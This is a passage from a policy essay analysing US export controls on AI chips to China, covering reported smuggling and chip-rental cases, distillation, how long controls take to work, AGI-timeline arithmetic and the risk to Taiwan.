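One server shows how hard it is to track the chips. Chinese financial records list a server with restricted Blackwell chips at a site in Shanghai and name the Taiwanese company Gigabyte as its maker. Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026) and cited an American export licence (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026). The records and Gigabyte's account could both be accurate, in which case the licence did not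 keep the chips out of China.

### Megaspeed

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department blocked chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, according to a New York Times report summarised in McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars, and bought chips without needing a licence because on paper it was Singaporean. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that it acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth up to $4.8 billion.

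The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. These dates come from a joint statement by the two departments in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). McGuire adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after that. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, which could buy chips without a licence because it was in the United States.

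The matter became public in November 2026, after Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang had said for years that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China illegally, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). But on December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had become suspicious of Megaspeed when the company refused to let visiting Nvidia staff look inside some boxes of servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

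Huang conceded that smuggling happens. But when Senator Warren accused him of lying, he replied that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing.

The number of chips Megaspeed sent to China, the most important fact for export policy, is still unknown. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls his answers evasive. Many of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed reportedly acquired may be running in South-East Asian data centres for customers such as Alibaba. Malaysia's customs service is checking whether Megaspeed's local unit re-exported any, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive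 census" of its chips, as CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports. If outsiders could check that census, it would be the first good evidence of how many chips went to China.

### Rented chips

A Chinese lab can use a chip without bringing it into China. Its engineers can send their data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The lab can then run the model in China on Huawei's chips, which are better suited to inference than to training.

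Chinese companies could legally use restricted American chips in other countries for most purposes until BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, because the controls covered the sale of chips and not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on such chips in South-East Asia. At the December hearing, Senator Scott referred to reports of Chinese developers doing the same in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's transcript.

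The amount of rented computing power is as uncertain as the number of smuggled chips, and CSIS left both out of its totals. Renting is probably more useful than smuggling for training large models, because a cloud company can openly build one large cluster and maintain it with the manufacturer's help, while smugglers have to move hardware in batches and hide it. The main disadvantage for the lab is that Washington can order the cloud company to stop renting to it, though Washington can't take back a model the lab has already downloaded.

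### The compute gap in months

Published estimates of America's advantage in computing power range from threefold to almost fiftyfold, mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | American advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 3 times | Number of chips at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones |
| Study that Anthropic cites | 11 times | Computing power, if Washington tightens China's access |
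| Epoch AI | About 25 times | Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2026 |
| Institute for Progress | 21 to 49 times | Computing power produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling |

The CSIS figure is low because it counts every chip equally. About 1.9 million of the 4.6 million chips it projected for China were H20s or similar models, and 1.9 million H20s have only as much processing power as about 280,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress's range depends on whether one measures Blackwell chips at 4-bit or 8-bit precision, and it assumes no leakage. The elevenfold figure comes closest to what supporters of controls hope to achieve, but it too assumes a tighter policy than was in place when Anthropic cited it.

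The earlier formula for China's delay assumed fourfold growth, but it works for any yearly growth in effective compute. With R as the American advantage and g as the growth factor,

lead in months = 12 × log R / log g

The right value of g depends on how China's stock of chips changes. If the stock stays the same and only methods improve, Amodei's guess of fourfold a year applies. If both countries' hardware grows as well, the lead is shorter, because China reaches any given level sooner. McGuire estimates that computing power for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Fourfold growth in hardware combined with fourfold gains from better methods would give sixteenfold growth a year, an illustrative rate based on two rough estimates.

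| American advantage | Lead at fourfold growth | Lead at sixteenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 times | 21 months | 10 months |
| 5.5 times (China doubles its compute through leakage) | 15 months | 7 months |
| 2.75 times (China quadruples it) | 9 months | 4 months |

Each doubling of China's computing power shortens the lead by six months at the slower rate and three months at the faster one. Leakage can shorten the lead this much because China starts with so little computing power that chips that would hardly change America's total could double China's.

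The Megaspeed case shows why the national ratio can still mislead. If all 136,000 of its chips were H100s and went to China, adding them to Huawei's 2026 output would reduce America's lead by about five weeks, assuming fourfold annual growth. The effect on a single lab that received them all would be far larger. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips in early 2025, so another 136,000 would have nearly quadrupled its stock, which is almost a year of growth at the same rate. This supports Harithas's view that concentration matters more than national totals.

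The formula also predicts a larger gap between American and Chinese models than the four to eight months researchers have found. That lag corresponds to an American advantage in computing power of 1.6 to 2.5 times if computing power grows fourfold a year, or 2.5 to 6.3 times if it grows sixteenfold. Leaked chips, the concentration of computing power in a few labs, and the large share of American computing power that serves customers instead of training models could explain part of the difference. Anthropic attributes much of it to distillation.

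### Distillation

To distil a model, a lab sends it many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This saves computing power because the original developer has already done the computation needed to find good answers. Suppose a model initially solves a certain kind of hard problem once in 64 attempts. A developer training it by trial and error has to generate and check about 64 attempts for each correct solution. A lab that distils the finished model can get a correct solution from it on nearly every attempt.

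A lab that copies another lab's model still needs a capable model of its own to start from, chips to train it on, and access to the model it is copying. Anthropic says that Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions and those of other American companies.

If distillation explains most of China's progress, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power is a poor guide to how far China lags. China would trail each American release mainly by the time it takes to collect the new model's answers and train on them. Even a fiftyfold advantage in chips might give America a lead of only a few months.

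Anthropic's evidence shows that distillation is common but not how much it helps the labs. Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" the labs' business model depends on, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that saves labs from building their own training data. Neither source compares a model trained on American models' answers with the same model trained without them. Anthropic also credits the labs' "world-class talent" and access to American chips, but doesn't estimate how much each factor contributes.

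Copying may not explain everything. A developer can train a model on another model's answers, but those answers don't reveal how the other model works inside. DeepSeek's low running costs depend partly on the design of its models, which it had to work out or learn from published research. But low costs matter less to the model gap than ability on hard tasks, which distillation transfers best. Distillation probably helps Chinese labs a good deal, though nobody has shown how many months it is worth.

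### What Chinese developers say about scarcity

Chinese labs report a shortage of chips. McGuire writes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in its V3.2 technical paper in December 2025. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact.

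These executives may exaggerate the shortage, since they want to buy American chips and a shortage helps explain why their models trail. But they are contradicting their government's line. According to Anthropic, it is mainly officials and state media in China who call the controls futile. The labs' behaviour also fits the complaint, because they would have little reason to rent chips in Malaysia or pay smugglers if they had enough at home.

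China's estimated demand for American chips is further evidence of a shortage. The Institute for Progress estimates that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if Washington removed all restrictions, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025). If these were H200s, they would provide more than twice the processing power of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

Money also partly explains the compute gap. American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire attributes this mainly to the controls, arguing that Chinese companies spend little because they can't get the chips to fill a data centre. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese labs also lack the revenue and capital to match American spending. If Anthropic is right, ending the controls would narrow the gap but not close it, and Chinese developers would still face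 some of the scarcity they describe.

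## How long a control takes to work, compared with the time left

In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to Nvidia's H800. Thirteen months later DeepSeek was training V3 on H800s that it already had. A chip control stops new purchases but leaves a lab with its existing stock, so it takes a while to weaken the models China can train. A ban that takes five years to work can't affect a model that is three years away, but people who argue about chips and AI timelines seldom estimate this delay.

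### From a chip ban to a weaker model

In a discussion under David Manheim's *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erich Grunewald, who has researched Chinese chipmaking, estimated that a company takes 6 to 12 months to buy and install AI chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. At that pace, a Chinese lab that ordered chips on January 1, 2027 would have them running between July 2027 and January 2028, and would release a model trained on them between January 2028 and July 2029. If BIS banned the chips on the day of the order, the ban would make little difference to the lab's releases until that model was due.

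That is a delay of 12 to 30 months, or longer for a lab that has stockpiled chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, a few months before the first controls. RAND says slow updates to the rules gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. Old chips also become more useful as methods improve. RAND estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so after two years the same chips can do what once took eight times as many. American labs gain from better methods too, so the Chinese lab doesn't catch up this way, but it keeps releasing better models, which makes the ban look like a failure.

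Heim and Huang made a similar point in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, soon after DeepSeek released R1. They wrote that Chinese companies were still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, and that the real test would come when the companies had to upgrade or expand them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* added that BIS had fixed its threshold in 2023 while Nvidia kept improving its chips. Each new generation takes two to three years to develop and ship, so the range of performance that China can't buy widens with each one.

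Supporters of the controls were right that DeepSeek's R1 came too early to count for much against them. But unless they set a date by which the controls should work, they can excuse any disappointing result by asking for more time. Grunewald's upper estimate of thirty months, counted from October 2023, puts that date at April 2026. Supporters who think the gap between US and Chinese AI has been too small since then can no longer say the controls are too new, so they have to blame leaks and copying, as Anthropic does.

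A ban affects running models sooner than training them, because a lab can run models on a chip as soon as it is installed. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their computing power for deployment, and that deployment also produces data for training later models. They think controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run.

The US government can act fastest on rented chips, because the lab using them doesn't have them on its own premises. A week after the remote-access rule took effect in November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI's next flagship model, already delayed by American labs' safeguards against distillation, might slip from the end of the year to early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases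 to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. A lab's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old on average if it releases yearly. Moonshot would therefore be about three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before.

These forecasts come from unnamed people, and an embattled lab has reasons to exaggerate. The rental market did show some early signs, though. The Business Times also reported that the hourly price of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, and that data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

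### Memory and chipmaking tools

Controls on memory take longer to work because they don't reduce Huawei's chip output until the company runs short of memory. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* asked whether Chinese stockpiling had already made the new rules partly obsolete. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would use up its stock of foreign memory in 2026, which suggests that stockpiling did weaken the rules for about two years. Installing chips and training models would take another 12 to 30 months, so the main effect on Chinese models would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

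Controls on chipmaking tools take even longer to work, because a factory has to install a new machine, learn to use it and raise the share of chips that work before its chips reach a lab. Grunewald thought it was clear by 2023 that the 2019 block on extreme ultraviolet machines was limiting SMIC. He expected a tool control imposed in 2025 to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and to affect Chinese models around 2030. Manheim pointed to TSMC's factory in Arizona, which produced its first chips five years after it was announced.

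| New control on | What has to happen first | Delay before Chinese models suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | The cloud company ends the contract | Months |
| Finished chips | The lab outgrows its existing stock | 1 to 2.5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Huawei uses up its stockpile | 3 to 4.5 years |
| Chipmaking tools | Chinese factories fall behind | About 5 years |

### The exchange under Manheim's post

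Manheim argued that chip policy fails on any timeline. If AI takes off soon, policies on chip factories and power stations come too late, because they matter over the next decade and "not before 2028". If AI develops gradually, adding perhaps 1 to 5 percent a year to economic growth, the benefits go to whoever uses it best, wherever the chips are. He compared a ban to a large tax, which raises the price for Chinese buyers but doesn't stop the trade.

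Peter Wildeford, who works on export-control policy, objected that timelines aren't simply short or long. He thought controls mattered a lot for timelines between 2025 and 2035, and that China was much less likely to catch up on chipmaking before 2035 than after. He also denied that using AI and owning chips are separate matters, since a country with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many AI agents, even if its models are no better.

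Manheim accepted Grunewald's estimates of the delays but drew a different conclusion about tools. He said that someone who expects the decisive period to be under way by 2029 or 2030 gains nothing from a policy that only starts to work then.

Manheim conceded more on rented chips. He had assumed that Chinese labs could easily rent what they couldn't buy. Grunewald replied that major developers prefer chips they own or have to themselves, and that the US government could probably deny China most of the world's rentable computing power if it wanted to. Manheim said this had changed his view substantially. He added a note to the post saying that Grunewald's points probably meant chip export controls would matter, though chip production policy still wouldn't. He called the overall question "very much unclear".

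I think he was right to hold out on factories.

A new ban on chipmaking machines is too slow to affect AGI in 2028. His argument fails for finished chips, because a ban on those starts to work several years before China can do without them. How much those years matter depends on how likely AGI is to arrive during them.

### A control's useful window

A control is useful from when it begins to weaken Chinese models until Chinese substitutes are good enough and plentiful enough to replace the American products China can't buy. It doesn't help if AGI arrives before this period, because it hasn't started to work, or after it, because China no longer needs those products.

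Two invented forecasts show how much the delay matters. The "early" forecast has a median at the end of 2028, meaning a 50 percent chance of AGI by then, and the "late" forecast has a median at the end of 2040. Neither is anyone's real view. Let t be the number of years after the end of 2026 and m the number of years to the median. In both forecasts, the chance that AGI has arrived by time t is

P(t) = t² / (t² + m²)

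with m = 2 for the early forecast and m = 14 for the late one. The chance that AGI arrives in a window from a to b is P(b) − P(a).

Suppose that Washington imposes new controls at the end of 2026, and that the window closes at the end of 2035, roughly when Wildeford thinks China could catch up. A new ban on finished chips starts to work after about two years. On the early forecast, its chance of being in force at the right time is

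81/85 − 4/8 ≈ 95% − 50% = 45%

The table gives the same calculation for other controls and adds a middle forecast with a median at the end of 2032.

| Control | Window opens | Early (2028) | Middle (2032) | Late (2040) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chip controls | Already open | 95% | 69% | 29% |
| New limit on rented chips | Mid-2027 | 89% | 69% | 29% |
| New ban on finished chips | End of 2028 | 45% | 59% | 27% |
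| New ban on chipmaking tools | End of 2031 | 9% | 28% | 18% |

New bans on chips and tools do best under the middle forecast. With this formula, a control does best when the median is √(ab) years away. That is √(2 × 9), or about 4.2 years, for the chip ban (early 2031) and 6.7 years for the tool ban (autumn 2033).

The date when China will catch up in chipmaking is at least as uncertain as the date of AGI. Grunewald expected China to lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for at least another five years, and plausibly well into the 2030s. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire disputes Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

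| Window closes | Chip ban, early | Chip ban, late | Tool ban, early | Tool ban, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 30% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| End of 2035 | 45% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| End of 2040 | 48% | 48% | 12% | 39% |

Moving the closing date from 2035 to 2040 makes little difference under the early forecast, but it raises the chip ban's figure from 27 to 48 percent under the late one. Someone with short timelines should therefore worry mostly about how fast a control works, while someone with long timelines should worry mostly about how soon China can replace the product.

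Manheim also said that the time left should be measured to take-off, when AI progress speeds up sharply, rather than to the end of the process. This weakens the case for new controls. If take-off comes a year before AGI, the early forecast's median moves to the end of 2027, and the chip ban's figure drops from 45 to 19 percent.

These percentages are useful for ranking controls but don't measure their benefits. Even if AGI arrives inside a control's window, the control might change little, especially if AGI arrives just after the window opens or just before it closes. In a separate comment, Grunewald doubted that anyone has the data for a good model of chip controls, because little is known about who rents which chips, how much smuggling there is and how easily buyers can switch.

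### Keeping old controls when time is short

On the early forecast, existing chip controls score more than twice as high as a new chip ban. Their score slightly overstates the value of keeping them, because lifting a control also takes time to have an effect. If chips sold under a looser rule took nine months to arrive and start running, the score for existing controls would fall from 95 to 83 percent.

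When the chips and buyers are ready, loosening export controls can add chips to China's stock much faster than a new ban can remove them. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, describes orders from three Chinese companies for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock of that chip.

Existing tool controls, by contrast, have already limited the chips that China will have in 2028, and lifting them now would not affect Chinese models for about five years. On a very short timeline, Washington's decision to keep or lift them would therefore hardly change the outcome.

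Another of Wildeford's reasons for keeping old controls is that the main diplomatic harm to America has already happened, and easing them wouldn't win back China's trust. That is persuasive about the past, but some harms, such as lost sales, continue every year and add up to much less over two years than over fifteen. *alesziegler's quick takes* takes the opposite view, that a possibly short timeline to superintelligence is a reason to ease chip controls. Grunewald doubts that easing them unilaterally would make an international agreement more likely, and thinks the controls help if there is no agreement.

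### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Ding's objection that controls push China to replace American technology sooner carries more weight if timelines are long. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief that takes no side, calls the AI timeline the most important factor in choosing a policy. It quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who expects China to win in the long term because of the restrictions, unless AI has a large effect in the short term.

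The objection is that a control makes its own useful window close sooner. If a new chip ban moved the closing date from the end of 2035 to the end of 2033, the ban's figure would fall only from 45 to 42 percent on the early forecast, but by a third, from 27 to 18 percent, on the late forecast.

China's main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, long before the controls, then 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2019 round was about half again as large as the first, and the 2024 round was about two-thirds larger than the 2019 one. That is a modest acceleration, and the controls are only one possible cause. Washington was also already putting pressure on Chinese chipmaking in 2019, which makes it harder to compare funding before and after the controls. ICLE notes that SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest, before the first AI chip controls.

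Chris Miller, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks Beijing would probably have increased its support for SMIC even without controls. He expects SMIC would then have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. His evidence is the market for simpler chips, where China could buy the tools it needed and its expansion led Western companies to invest less. Nobody can check this counterfactual directly, but Beijing did build up its simpler-chip industry without an American ban to prompt it.

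Money also hasn't been enough to replace foreign chipmaking tools. Grunewald observed that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE, founded 23 years earlier, still hadn't produced an immersion lithography machine. SMIC buys these machines from ASML, and they are a generation simpler than extreme ultraviolet machines. According to ICLE, controls on tools have held SMIC's 7-nanometre output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned.

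The evidence suggests that tool controls extend the period in which chip controls work, by limiting what Chinese factories can make. Chip controls themselves probably shorten that period somewhat, because they give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. The low figures for a new tool ban therefore understate its value, since the ban would also give chip controls more time to work.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom ICLE also quotes, would tighten the controls on chipmaking tools and drop those on finished chips. This is reasonable if the late forecast is right, but under the early one it drops a control that is already working and relies on one that has a 9 percent chance of working in time. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) calls chip denial "more like a speed bump than a roadblock". That is probably right, but a delay of a few years may be all that someone with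 short timelines wants.

### The same test for lock-in

Selling American chips abroad also takes time to work. If lock-in takes about five years, sales that begin at the end of 2026 produce it around the end of 2031, and AGI could later undo it. If P(n) is the probability that AGI arrives within n years of the end of 2026, the chance that AGI arrives late enough for lock-in to form is 1 − P(5), and the chance that it arrives late enough for lock-in to form and last at least five years is 1 − P(10).

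| | Early (2028) | Middle (2032) | Late (2040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in forms before AGI | 14% | 59% | 89% |
| Lock-in lasts at least five years | 4% | 26% | 66% |

Under the early forecast, selling chips to create lock-in makes little sense, but under the late one it is a better choice than a new chip ban. Under the middle forecast, both have a 59 percent chance of working in time, so choosing between them also requires judging how much each result would be worth.

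The five-year delay doesn't apply to Chinese developers who already use CUDA. Nvidia's case for selling to them resembles the case for keeping an old control, because both depend on how quickly an existing benefit would disappear if the sales or the control ended.

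## What follows for controls if superintelligence is near, and if it is not

A government that can't tell whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2040 still has to decide on this year's chip licences. In January 2026 Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, proposed a way to do this in the journal Foreign Affairs. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a repost of their article. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers:

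- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", so that it hits limits for a while and stays uneven from task to task?
- Will it be hard or easy for a rival to catch up with a breakthrough?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later?

### Eight worlds and their advice on chips

The answers combine into eight possible "worlds".

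| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Advice on chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten them "to the limits of enforceability", at every layer of the supply chain |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | None directly; protect model weights, compute and talent |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
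| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | None directly; strengthen defences and spread American AI abroad |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Keep them, but don't let them hinder sales to other countries |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | None directly; keep the critical parts of AI at home |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | None directly; make American and allied systems the world's default |

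Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls directly only in the four worlds where China is racing. Their advice there depends more on how hard it is to catch up than on whether superintelligence arrives. They would keep the controls in World Five, where superintelligence never comes, but accept that controls could be useless in World Three, where it does.

A little arithmetic makes this clearer. Let s be the chance of superintelligence, h the chance that catching up is hard, and r the chance that China is racing. If the three are independent, the chance of being in World One or World Five, where Sullivan and Feldman clearly favour controls, is

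shr + (1 − s)hr = hr

The chance that controls are clearly worthwhile does not depend on the chance of superintelligence. Someone who puts h at 50 percent and r at 60 percent should give controls a 30 percent chance of being clearly worthwhile, whether they think superintelligence is almost certain or almost impossible. But superintelligence does affect how much is at stake if the controls work.

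The three answers aren't independent, though. Sullivan and Feldman think Beijing will decide whether to race partly by judging how fast AI is progressing, and would start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence. They also point out that American export controls can make catching up harder. Washington therefore can't find out how hard it is to catch up and then choose its controls, because the controls affect how hard it is.

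None of the questions includes a date, either. If AI stalled for ten years and then reached superintelligence in 2045, both answers to the question about progress would be partly right. A policymaker still needs a timeline to know which set of recommendations to follow this year.

Some of Sullivan and Feldman's advice holds in most of the worlds they consider. They say America needs computing power and the energy to run it, advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled immigrants and close allies. It also needs to manage the risks of AI and get its systems adopted abroad. This advice doesn't settle whether to sell chips to China. For such questions, Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to pick the world they think most likely, then check which policies they could reverse and which would do serious damage if they had guessed wrong.

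By that test, refusing a sale looks safer than approving one. BIS can approve a sale next year that it refused this year, but it can't recall chips that are already in China. Refusing also does lasting harm, since customers who switch to Huawei may not come back, but that harm builds up over years. An official who is unsure about the timeline therefore has some reason to keep the controls for now.

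### The Brookings case after the plateau failed to appear

Sullivan had called Trump's decision to allow H200 sales "nuts", but in February 2026 Brookings used his and Feldman's framework to defend it. Brookings argued that strict controls on the best chips make little sense if superintelligence isn't imminent, and defended the sales on the premise that AI scaling had "hit a wall".

Brookings supported the premise by noting that new models were improving only modestly on selected benchmarks and that the big language models had become hard to tell apart in practice. It expected future progress to come from useful applications such as Anthropic's coding tool.

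The premise was out of date within months. AI did not plateau in 2026, as Mythos Preview and the speed-up that Amodei reported in September showed. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* judged that models could not yet build their successors without human help but might be getting close.

The conditional could still apply if there were another reason to think superintelligence is far off. One possible reason is a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the survey but adds that estimated timelines have shortened rapidly since.

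Brookings also conceded that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was close and needed chips that only America had. Anyone who accepted that reasoning in February and has followed the news since should have moved towards tighter controls, unless they deny that America's chips are essential. Brookings notes that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, a model with coding abilities similar to Anthropic's, entirely on Chinese chips. If China can do that at scale, controls fail whether or not superintelligence is near. But one good model doesn't show that it can, and Huawei's total output is about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

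Brookings considered superintelligence but not how hard it is to catch up, yet Sullivan and Feldman would keep controls in World Five, which has no superintelligence. The conditional therefore covers fewer cases than it did originally. It holds up well if superintelligence is far off and catching up is easy. If catching up is hard, Brookings would also have to show that America loses more from the missed sales than it gains from slowing China, and it doesn't attempt that comparison.

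Rhodium's estimates help test whether controls still matter if the decisive year comes later. In its looser scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. In its stricter one, the government cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies. The last column below converts the difference between the two policies into months, using the earlier formula with fourfold yearly growth.

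| | American advantage, looser policy | American advantage, stricter policy | Extra lead from stricter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times | about 5 months |
| 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | about 11 months |
| 2030, if China's chip output grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times | about 4 months |

The stricter policy gains about as much time in 2030 as in 2027, and twice as much if Chinese chipmaking falls short of expectations. So expecting superintelligence in 2030 rather than 2027 isn't a reason to sell chips to China. The estimates end in 2030, so they don't cover superintelligence arriving in 2040, when China may be making plenty of good chips itself.

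### Four positions and who holds them

In this section, "near" means roughly three to five years away. The range comes from *The AI Balance of Power*, where Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in that time if scaling laws continue to hold.

Amodei thinks superintelligence is near and wants tighter export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Rhodium Group explains that controls are meant to make such a slowdown feasible by slowing China too. People who expect superintelligence soon can therefore favor tighter controls even if they want America to go more slowly.

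Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls who takes part in international meetings on AI safety, starts from a similar timeline but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in 2025 for The Cairo Review, he expected exponential progress towards AGI through 2027. He argued that this made controls dangerous, because they made conflict more likely and cooperation on safety harder in the years when both mattered most. He proposed easing controls on some technologies, such as chips for running models, to build confidence during talks with Beijing.

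Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, argues for strict controls on grounds that don't depend on superintelligence. He writes that the contest with China has "no end date", but that relaxing controls on advanced computing would surrender one of America's most decisive advantages. Computing power speeds up nearly every field of science and military technology, and he sees no meaningful separation in China between civilian and military work. David Feith writes for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap is widening. That lead is useful in any long rivalry. Better AI also helps governments watch their citizens, and BIS cited mass surveillance as one reason for the diffusion rule.

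Triolo disputes the military part, saying that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. That may be true, but most of those companies publish their models' weights, so the armed forces can download them too.

| | Tighten controls | Sell more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is near | Amodei: America has a short time to use its lead in compute, and can slow down safely only if China does too | Triolo: controls raise the risk of conflict and spoil safety talks when both matter most |
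| It is far off, or the date is unimportant | Sullivan: computing power brings scientific and military advantages in a rivalry with no end | Brookings: without a decisive breakthrough, America loses a huge market for little benefit |

### Whether controls endanger Taiwan

Taiwan makes nearly all of the chips that American AI labs depend on. China needed Taiwan's chips too, so people used to think it would avoid a war that cut off the supply. ICLE warns that export controls might weaken this "silicon shield". If China can't buy Taiwan's best chips anyway, its leaders might calculate that a war would hurt America's economy more than their own.

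Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that a short timeline gives Beijing another motive to attack Taiwan. If Beijing came to believe that America was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, an attack could achieve unification and cut off America's chips at the same time. Beijing would also have a reason to act soon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought America was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, but when they wrote, those chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Xi has told his army to be ready to invade by 2027. Defense One (2025) likewise found China's harassment of Taiwan more menacing if Beijing expects AGI within four years.

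Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons why Xi may hold back. China's economy is fragile, its army has little combat experience, and Beijing may think the talk of AGI is hype. They expect politics to matter far more than AI in any decision about Taiwan.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao observes that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models and would want it without any economic benefit. Chinese regulators are also considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign chipmakers such as TSMC, which is good evidence against a plan to seize TSMC's factories. But China could still want to destroy or blockade them, and it would have less to lose by doing so if it no longer relied on Taiwanese chips.

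Timing also limits the danger. Losing Taiwan would affect American labs much as a chip ban affects Chinese ones. They would keep the chips they had, and Grunewald's estimates suggest that 12 to 30 months would pass before the loss affected their new models. If AGI were a year away, an invasion would probably come too late to stop it, and if it were ten years away, America would have time to build factories elsewhere. Beijing's motive to invade is strongest if it expects AGI in roughly two to five years, which is close to what many people with short timelines expect.

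Selling more chips probably wouldn't remove Beijing's motive to act against Taiwan. Even under Rhodium's looser policy, America would have seven times as much computing power as China in 2027. To make Beijing feel safe, Washington would have to sell far more than Triolo proposes. The controls probably add to the danger over Taiwan, but less than the politics do.

### Whether a lead invites attack

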